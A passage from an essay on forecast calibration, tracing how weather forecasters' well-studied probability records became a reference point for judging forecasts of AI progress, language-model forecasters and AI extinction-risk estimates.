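Murphy's explanation, lack of practice and artificial conditions, doesn't seem to account for these forecasts being too high. The national program was seven years old by then, and Murphy and Winkler assumed that the forecasts made after seeing the guidance were the official ones. But the results come from a single winter in places where local features such as mountains strongly affect precipitation. The forecasts also covered several towns and periods at once, so they contain fewer independent tests than their number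 suggests.

In St. Louis, 14 forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at one gauge is also rain in the area, so the area's probability must be at least as high as the highest gauge's. The forecasters nevertheless made it lower on 59 of 770 occasions, and equal on 685. Murphy and Winkler (1977) report in *Experimental Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts for a Forecast Area* that the point forecasts were quite reliable, while the area forecasts tended to be too low.

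They repeated the experiment in the summer of 1974 at Rapid City, South Dakota, this time printing the definitions on the forecast sheets. The nine forecasters there made reliable forecasts of both kinds. They also distinguished between places, giving an average chance of 8% at the airport and 21% at Brownsville in the Black Hills.

### Two ways to forecast a temperature

The Denver experiment tested whether forecasters could put probabilities on temperatures. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes four forecasters with an average of 26 years in the job and nearly six years of experience with probabilities. Two gave one range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the day's high or low, and another that they thought had a 75% chance. The other two gave the chance that the temperature would fall inside each of two fixed-width ranges, 5°F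 and 9°F wide, centered on their best estimate.

| Kind of range | Average stated probability | Share of temperatures inside |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster sets the width | 50% | 45% |
| Forecaster sets the width | 75% | 73% |
| Fixed width, 5°F | 60% | 46% |
| Fixed width, 9°F | 80% | 66% |

The forecasters who set the width made 132 forecasts, and chance would produce a gap of about 5 percentage points in that many. The gaps of 14 points in the 122 fixed-width forecasts are too large to be due to chance. The two forecasters who made them gave probabilities that were too high, which for a range around a best estimate means they were too sure of the temperature.

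The method may explain the difference. Forecasters who set the width never had to think of a percentage. They chose a temperature they thought the actual one was equally likely to be above or below, then divided each half in the same way to get the limits of the 50% range. Dividing the outer parts again gave the limits of the 75% range. But only two forecasters used each method, and none used both, so one pair may simply have been better calibrated.

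In 1977, Murphy and Winkler concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Yates reproduced the paper's diagram for one Chicago forecaster, Forecaster B, who gave the chance of precipitation 12 hours ahead. This forecaster came much closer to perfect calibration than to perfect resolution. Bickel and Kim cite an average skill of about 31% relative to the base rate for the Weather Service forecasts in the same paper, so well-calibrated forecasts still left much of the weather unpredicted.

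Most other groups of people had been less well calibrated, and few had comparable records. Murphy and Winkler's review *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) describes meteorology as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail.

### The joint distribution

In 1987 Murphy and Winkler proposed a general framework for verification. Its starting point is the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, a table showing how often each forecast occurred together with each outcome. For forecaster B in the hundred-day example, the table has four entries:

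| Forecast | Wet days | Dry days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 54 |
| 60% | 24 | 16 |

Apart from the order of the days, this is everything the record contains about the relationship between forecasts and weather. If f is the forecast and x the outcome, probability theory gives two ways to divide it up:

p(f, x) = p(f) p(x | f) = p(x) p(f | x)

The rows give p(f), how often B used each forecast, and p(x | f), how often it rained after each one. A reliability diagram shows p(f) as a bar chart and p(x | f) as points. The columns give p(x), the base rate, and p(f | x), how often B gave each forecast before wet days and before dry days. B said 60% before 24 of the 30 wet days but before only 16 of the 70 dry ones. The more the forecasts before wet days differ from those before dry days, the better the forecaster discriminates between the two.

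A single score can hide a fault that the full table reveals. Wilks used the framework on US outlooks for temperature and precipitation up to a year ahead. Their overall skill was very low, but the diagrams showed that warm seasons were more common after forecasters gave them a higher chance. The forecast probabilities didn't match the observed frequencies mainly because forecasters had not allowed for 1995–98 being warmer and wetter than their baseline climate of 1961–90.

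### The Weather Channel

Most of the forecasts in these studies came from government forecasters. Bickel and Kim applied the 1987 framework to a commercial provider, The Weather Channel, using 169,163 rain probabilities from its website for 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006. The forecasts covered the same day through nine days ahead.

The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts from 40 to 90% passed Bickel and Kim's test of calibration. The test allows larger errors for forecasts that The Weather Channel seldom used. It gave 234 forecasts of 70%, for example, so the frequency of rain could differ from 70% by nearly 8 points and still pass. The low forecasts were clearly wrong. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. The average same-day forecast was 23%, but it rained 18% of the time. The gap was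 larger from April to September, when the average forecast was 26% and it rained 18% of the time.

Bickel and Kim trace part of the problem to the forecasters' software. Forecasters edited a description rather than the probability itself, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated 0% and 20% as nearly the same.

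Skill relative to the base rate declined as the forecasts looked further ahead:

| Days ahead | Skill |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 6 | 5% |
| 7 | 0.4% |
| 8 | −12% |
| 9 | −8% |

Some decline in skill is unavoidable, but a forecaster can avoid negative skill by always giving the base rate, about 21% here, which has a skill of 0. The Weather Channel gave a 60% chance of rain in 4,082 of its 16,815 eight-day forecasts, and 50% in only 95. At nine days, the frequency of rain varied only from 12% to 32% across the probabilities it used, so no forecast outside that range was justified. Human forecasters rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead, so these were essentially a computer's forecasts. Bickel and Kim conclude that people added considerable skill at shorter range, although they also made the low probabilities worse.

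### AI weather models

The newest weather models use machine learning and forecast more accurately than conventional physical models, with far less computing per forecast. To express uncertainty, they produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same day. The actual weather should fall within the middle 90% of the ensemble 90% of the time.

In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), Asch, Rossellini and colleagues checked the calibration of forecast ranges from three leading AI models over 2022–2024: GenCast from Google DeepMind, NeuralGCM from Google Research, which also uses physical equations, and AIFS-ENS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The temperature and precipitation ranges were generally too narrow, so the models were overconfident. Exceptions included some of NeuralGCM's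 precipitation ranges, which were too wide.

A simple running correction fixed most of this. For a 90% range, it widens later ranges after each miss and narrows them by one-ninth as much after each hit, so the adjustments balance when one forecast in ten misses. Average coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days, and a standard measure of overall accuracy barely changed.

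Coverage was worse on extreme days, when the temperature or precipitation exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date, and the correction only partly helped. Asch and colleagues conclude that the models assign the wrong probabilities to extremes. However, some loss of coverage on these days doesn't prove miscalibration, because selecting days by what happened makes the test hard for any forecaster. For example, in a stable climate, a forecaster who always gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the local climate is perfectly calibrated but misses on every selected day.

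Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, used a test that avoids this difficulty. They compared the forecast chance of exceeding a high wind speed with how often the wind exceeded it, then checked whether the winds above that speed were as strong as the forecasts implied. Three kinds of statistical and machine-learning models for UK wind speeds all failed, including the more flexible ones. Training the models to do better on extreme winds improved those forecasts but made the forecasts of ordinary winds less well calibrated. These models adjust the output of other weather models, so their failure doesn't show how GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS would do on the same test.

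## Why writers on AI forecasting cite weather forecasters

Weather forecasters became an example for other fields because most other people were less well calibrated. In 1976 Lichtenstein and colleagues compared the weather studies with two decades of psychology experiments and concluded that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and that most other people were not, usually because they were overconfident.

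The psychologists had mostly used general-knowledge questions. In one experiment, 40 members of the armed forces answered 50 questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970, and gave the probability that each answer was right. They were very overconfident, and so were employees of a research institute and British undergraduates in similar tests. People did even worse when they estimated unknown quantities. When they gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, the value fell outside 20 to 50% of the time.

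Professional training was not enough to prevent overconfidence. In 1962 Stuart Oskamp asked undergraduates, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists to tell psychiatric patients from medical ones using 200 personality-test profiles. All three groups were generally overconfident, but on the easiest profiles they were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. Other experiments also found overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, so differences in question difficulty may explain part of the gap in calibration between weather forecasters and other people.

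The review also included an exception, a 1971 study by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein in which forecasters gave probabilities for fixed ranges and were poorly calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought daily practice with probabilities might explain why weather forecasters usually did well, but they presented this as an assumption that needed more research.

### From rain to AI

The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the 1976 review, in which Lichtenstein and colleagues also considered uses beyond weather forecasting. One of their examples of a statement that might need a probability was "They are planning an attack." They also discussed a government study of nuclear reactor safety that relied on ranges for failure rates. They warned that if experts make such ranges too narrow at every level of an analysis, the errors compound.

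Popular books later brought the example to a wider audience. Nate Silver gave weather forecasting a chapter in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) as a rare success among fields that make predictions. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner used a meteorologist's 70% chance of rain to explain calibration in *Superforecasting* (2015). They noted that checking calibration works well for daily weather forecasts and less well for forecasts of presidential elections.

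Tetlock was also one of the leaders of the Good Judgment Project, which won a series of forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran from 2011 to 2015. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe how thousands of volunteers gave the project more than a million probabilities on over 500 questions about elections, wars, epidemics and the like. IARPA scored them by Brier's rule. (The chapter's worked example mixes up the two versions of the score. It writes out Brier's original sum for a 60% forecast but prints the one-event results, 0.16 and 0.36.)

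Writers on AI seem to rarely name weather forecasters as the standard to meet, and more often use rain to explain what a good forecast is. One example is *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the forecasting website Metaculus, said that "I think it's going to rain tomorrow" could mean anything from 51% to 90%, and that good forecasters should be well calibrated. Critch, an AI researcher, called calibration "a property of averages" and argued that people who write down specific predictions and check them learn which of their own judgments to trust. Aguirre also cited the weather as an example of limited predictability, because small errors in initial measurements grow until forecasts weeks ahead become useless.

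Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, use the example of weather forecasters indirectly. They judge predictions of human-level AI against a list of conditions under which experts do well, including repetitive tasks and prompt feedback. Much of the list comes from the psychologist James Shanteau, who in 1992 counted weather forecasters among the experts who perform well.

The full argument has three premises: weather forecasters are calibrated; they became calibrated by making many similar forecasts with clear outcomes and quick feedback; and people who forecast AI can get the same conditions. The weather record supports the first for many rain forecasts made a day or so ahead, though not for all offices or all parts of the probability scale. The other two are harder to establish.

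### What practice teaches

Several experiments suggest that feedback improves calibration. In 1958 Pauline and Joe Adams had 14 people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them their calibration curves after each of five sessions. The gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy shrank by 48% on average. It grew by 36% among six others who saw only a tally of the confidence levels they had used.

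The psychologist Gideon Keren argued in 1987 that the kind of question also matters. A weather forecaster's questions are related, because each rain forecast uses the same sorts of evidence and each result helps with the next forecast. Learning which magazine sold more copies, by contrast, doesn't help someone answer another general-knowledge question, such as one about Brazil's population. Keren tested bridge players, who repeatedly judge whether they can make a contract. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated and the amateurs were overconfident.

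This explains the contrast in the 1976 review better than practice with probabilities alone does. But some of the skill may carry over to new tasks. In another experiment by the Adamses, eight people received feedback on their calibration while judging colored dots, general statements and lifted weights. They were then better calibrated on word pairs than eight people who had received no feedback.

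Feedback also requires a written record. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found in 1975 that people misremembered their own forecasts, recalling higher probabilities than they had given for events that later happened and lower ones for events that did not. A weather service keeps the forecasts and the rain measurements, so its forecasters don't need to rely on memory. AI forecasters can easily copy this practice by posting their probabilities on a site such as Metaculus.

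Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive meet few of the other conditions. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 such predictions and found that gaps of 50 years between experts were common. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The similarity between experts and non-experts gives no sign of expertise, though it doesn't prove that experts knew no more than anyone else, since most of the dates had not arrived. Armstrong and Sotala recommended breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions that can be checked.

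### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to many events, and the question is whether such events really happen 10% of the time or 20%. If the forecaster is calibrated, the observed frequency over n independent forecasts has a standard error, its typical chance deviation, of √(0.1 × 0.9/n). A common rule is to ask for a gap of two standard errors. The gap here is 0.1, so

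n = 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.1² = 36

Rarer events need far more forecasts:

| Stated probability | Alternative | Forecasts needed | Time at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 36 | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 2% | about 400 | 13 months |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 4,000 | 11 years |

These numbers apply only to forecasts of that one probability, so a person who spreads forecasts evenly over 0, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% needs nearly 400 questions to have 36 in each group. Adding forecasters doesn't make up for a shortage of events. The Good Judgment Project collected a million forecasts, but they concerned about 500 questions and so can be checked against only about 500 outcomes.

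A forecast of human extinction this century has one outcome. If the event happens, nobody will be left to score it.

### When the questions have nothing in common

Tournaments can get larger samples by mixing subjects, and the Brier score still works on the mixture. Murphy's split of the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty is harder to apply, because it needs a meaningful base rate. Unlike the frequency of rain, the share of questions whose answer is "yes" depends on how the organizers worded them.

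Rewording questions can change the uncertainty and resolution terms of the Brier score without changing what the forecaster knows. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions. The forecaster says 90% on 50 of them, and the answer is yes to 45. On the other 50 the forecaster says 10%, and the answer is yes to 5. The base rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25, resolution is 0.16, reliability is 0 and the Brier score is 0.09. If the wording of the second 50 is reversed, so that "Will the president leave office?" becomes "Will the president stay?", the same forecaster says 90% every time and the answer is yes 90 times. The Brier score is still 0.09, but uncertainty falls to 0.09 and resolution to 0.

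Edgar Merkle and Robert Hartman deal with this in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (2018) by repeatedly rearranging the answer labels and averaging the results. Competitors in the IARPA tournaments updated their forecasts daily, so a question open for months would count for much more than one open for a week. Merkle and Hartman therefore give each day's forecast less weight the longer its question was open. They also add imaginary answers with a probability of 0 until every question has the same number of answers, because the original questions had between two and five.

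A simpler check on mixed questions needs no base rate. Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* compares a forecaster's Brier score with the score expected if every stated probability f is correct, which is the average of f(1 − f). Someone who says 90% on ten questions has an expected score of 0.09. If only seven of the events happen, the actual score is 0.25, a clear sign of overconfidence. A forecaster who says 50% every time always passes this check, because the expected and actual scores are both 0.25.

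These fixes make tournament scores easier to interpret, but they don't make the questions related in Keren's sense. A forecaster may be calibrated across all the questions while being overconfident about AI and underconfident about elections.

### AI questions that can be scored

Among forecasts about AI, those covering the next year or so come closest to weather forecasting, because the answers arrive within months. Organizers can ask, for example, whether a model will reach a certain score on a test or how much revenue a company will earn. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a contest of this kind with 421 participants, who had mostly heard of it through posts and a newsletter from AI Digest. They tended to be early in their careers, to expect powerful AI fairly soon and to think a catastrophe relatively likely, so good scores from them would not show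 that AI researchers in general forecast well. Because the questions all concern the same year, many answers would also change together if AI advanced faster than expected, and 20 questions may provide far fewer than 20 independent tests.

AI forecasts are harder to score than rain forecasts because each AI milestone needs its own definition. Meteorologists could use a single threshold to decide whether traces of rain in Hartford counted as rain. According to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the experts in that survey seemed well calibrated, and a reader who had done a similar exercise mostly agreed. But scorers disagreed about which milestones AI had reached. One thought that "write good Python code" should count as false because the question had required a particular kind of neural network to do it in a particular way.

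Forecasts over ten years or more have a much poorer record to learn from. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, looked at past exercises to see how accurate such forecasts tend to be, but found it difficult to learn much from them. The predictions were often too vague to judge.

### Language models as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves and can answer far more questions than a person can. Researchers can therefore collect large samples quickly, although each question still has only one outcome.

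ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with members of the public and with superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its top 2% of forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best model in October 2025, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The median member of the public ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier. In Metaculus's Summer 2025 Cup, an automated forecaster built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 37th of 551.

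By May 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, standard models on Metaculus were approaching the accuracy of the users' combined forecast but were still far behind the site's professional forecasters. Adding forecasting software improved results about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects to comparing AI models with superforecasters because the superforecasters' ForecastBench scores are two years old and the models now answer completely different questions. Hatch works for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, so he has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound because a Brier score depends on how hard the questions are. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 91% sure of every answer expects a score of about 0.08, while one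 who is 80% sure expects 0.16.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a report in which many forecasters said that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather, sports and finance, and less well on geopolitics, where data are sparse. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) similarly distinguishes between judgment based on a few facts and statistical models that learn from recurring data such as the weather. A good average on ForecastBench may therefore come largely from questions that resemble weather forecasting, and is weaker evidence about a model's forecasts of wars or of AI's own future.

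The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cites two guesses about when AI will match top human forecasters. Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two years.

Machine-learning researchers also use reliability diagrams to test models' confidence on questions whose answers are already known. Chuan Guo and colleagues used them in 2017 and found that modern neural networks were often overconfident.

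### The dispute over extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that a good forecasting record on other questions does not make someone's estimate of AI extinction risk trustworthy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts. Neither method works for AI extinction risk, because there are no similar past events and no reliable theory. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ enormously.

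Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, and events will do little to settle the disagreement. The superforecasters' median probability that humanity survives AI until 2100 is only 1.03 times the experts', so survival would be only weak evidence in the superforecasters' favor.

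Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring cannot expose someone who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. It would take about a trillion forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing F score better under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

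Those numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the tiny difference between them. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough under the Brier score. A reliability diagram would do better still. Events to which G gives 1% happen about 0.5% of the time, and by the two-standard-error rule about 1,600 such forecasts would reveal this. So it is possible in principle to detect when forecasters exaggerate rare risks, and meteorologists have enough forecasts to do it. For AI, nobody can assemble 1,600 comparable cases in which a catastrophe might have happened, and accuracy about other rare events may not carry over.

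Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the logarithmic score also encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who says 0 gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs. Under a proper score, though, an uncertain forecaster does best by stating the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who gives equal weight to one in a million and 1% should say about 0.5%, which is close to the high end but is also what they believe.

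Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that superforecasters become well calibrated on short-range questions with comparable past cases and a chance to correct mistakes, none of which exist for extinction. The essay also claims that no outcome could decide between an extinction estimate of 95% and one of 50%. That is true of the many estimates given without a deadline, but not of two with the same deadline, because survival past it would be ten times as likely under the lower estimate.

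Defenders of the estimates reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgment. Calling the risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but one that is harder to check. Mellers and colleagues describe the harm vague words can do. In 1961 the US military chiefs put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30% and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean a higher probability.

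Defenders also value that estimates change with the news. The combined Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while some commentators still expected no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. For AI, defenders suggest asking people in advance how much an event such as a major AI-enabled cyberattack would change their estimate. They would also give more weight to people who have been right about recent AI progress.

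That last proposal is the closest AI forecasters can come to the weather forecaster's daily check. It could show who understands the pace of progress, but it would be much less useful for judging whether people could keep control of a very capable system, where Narayanan and Kapoor see much of the uncertainty. They accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise and think the forecasts might help private decision makers. But they object to governments using the numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, because governments owe the public reasons that people can examine.

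*Not Even Wrong* proposes that governments act without such numbers, as they do when preparing for pandemics, by funding several approaches and setting thresholds for observable harm. This avoids false precision, but officials must still decide how much to spend on AI risks and how much on pandemics, which will depend partly on how likely they think each is.
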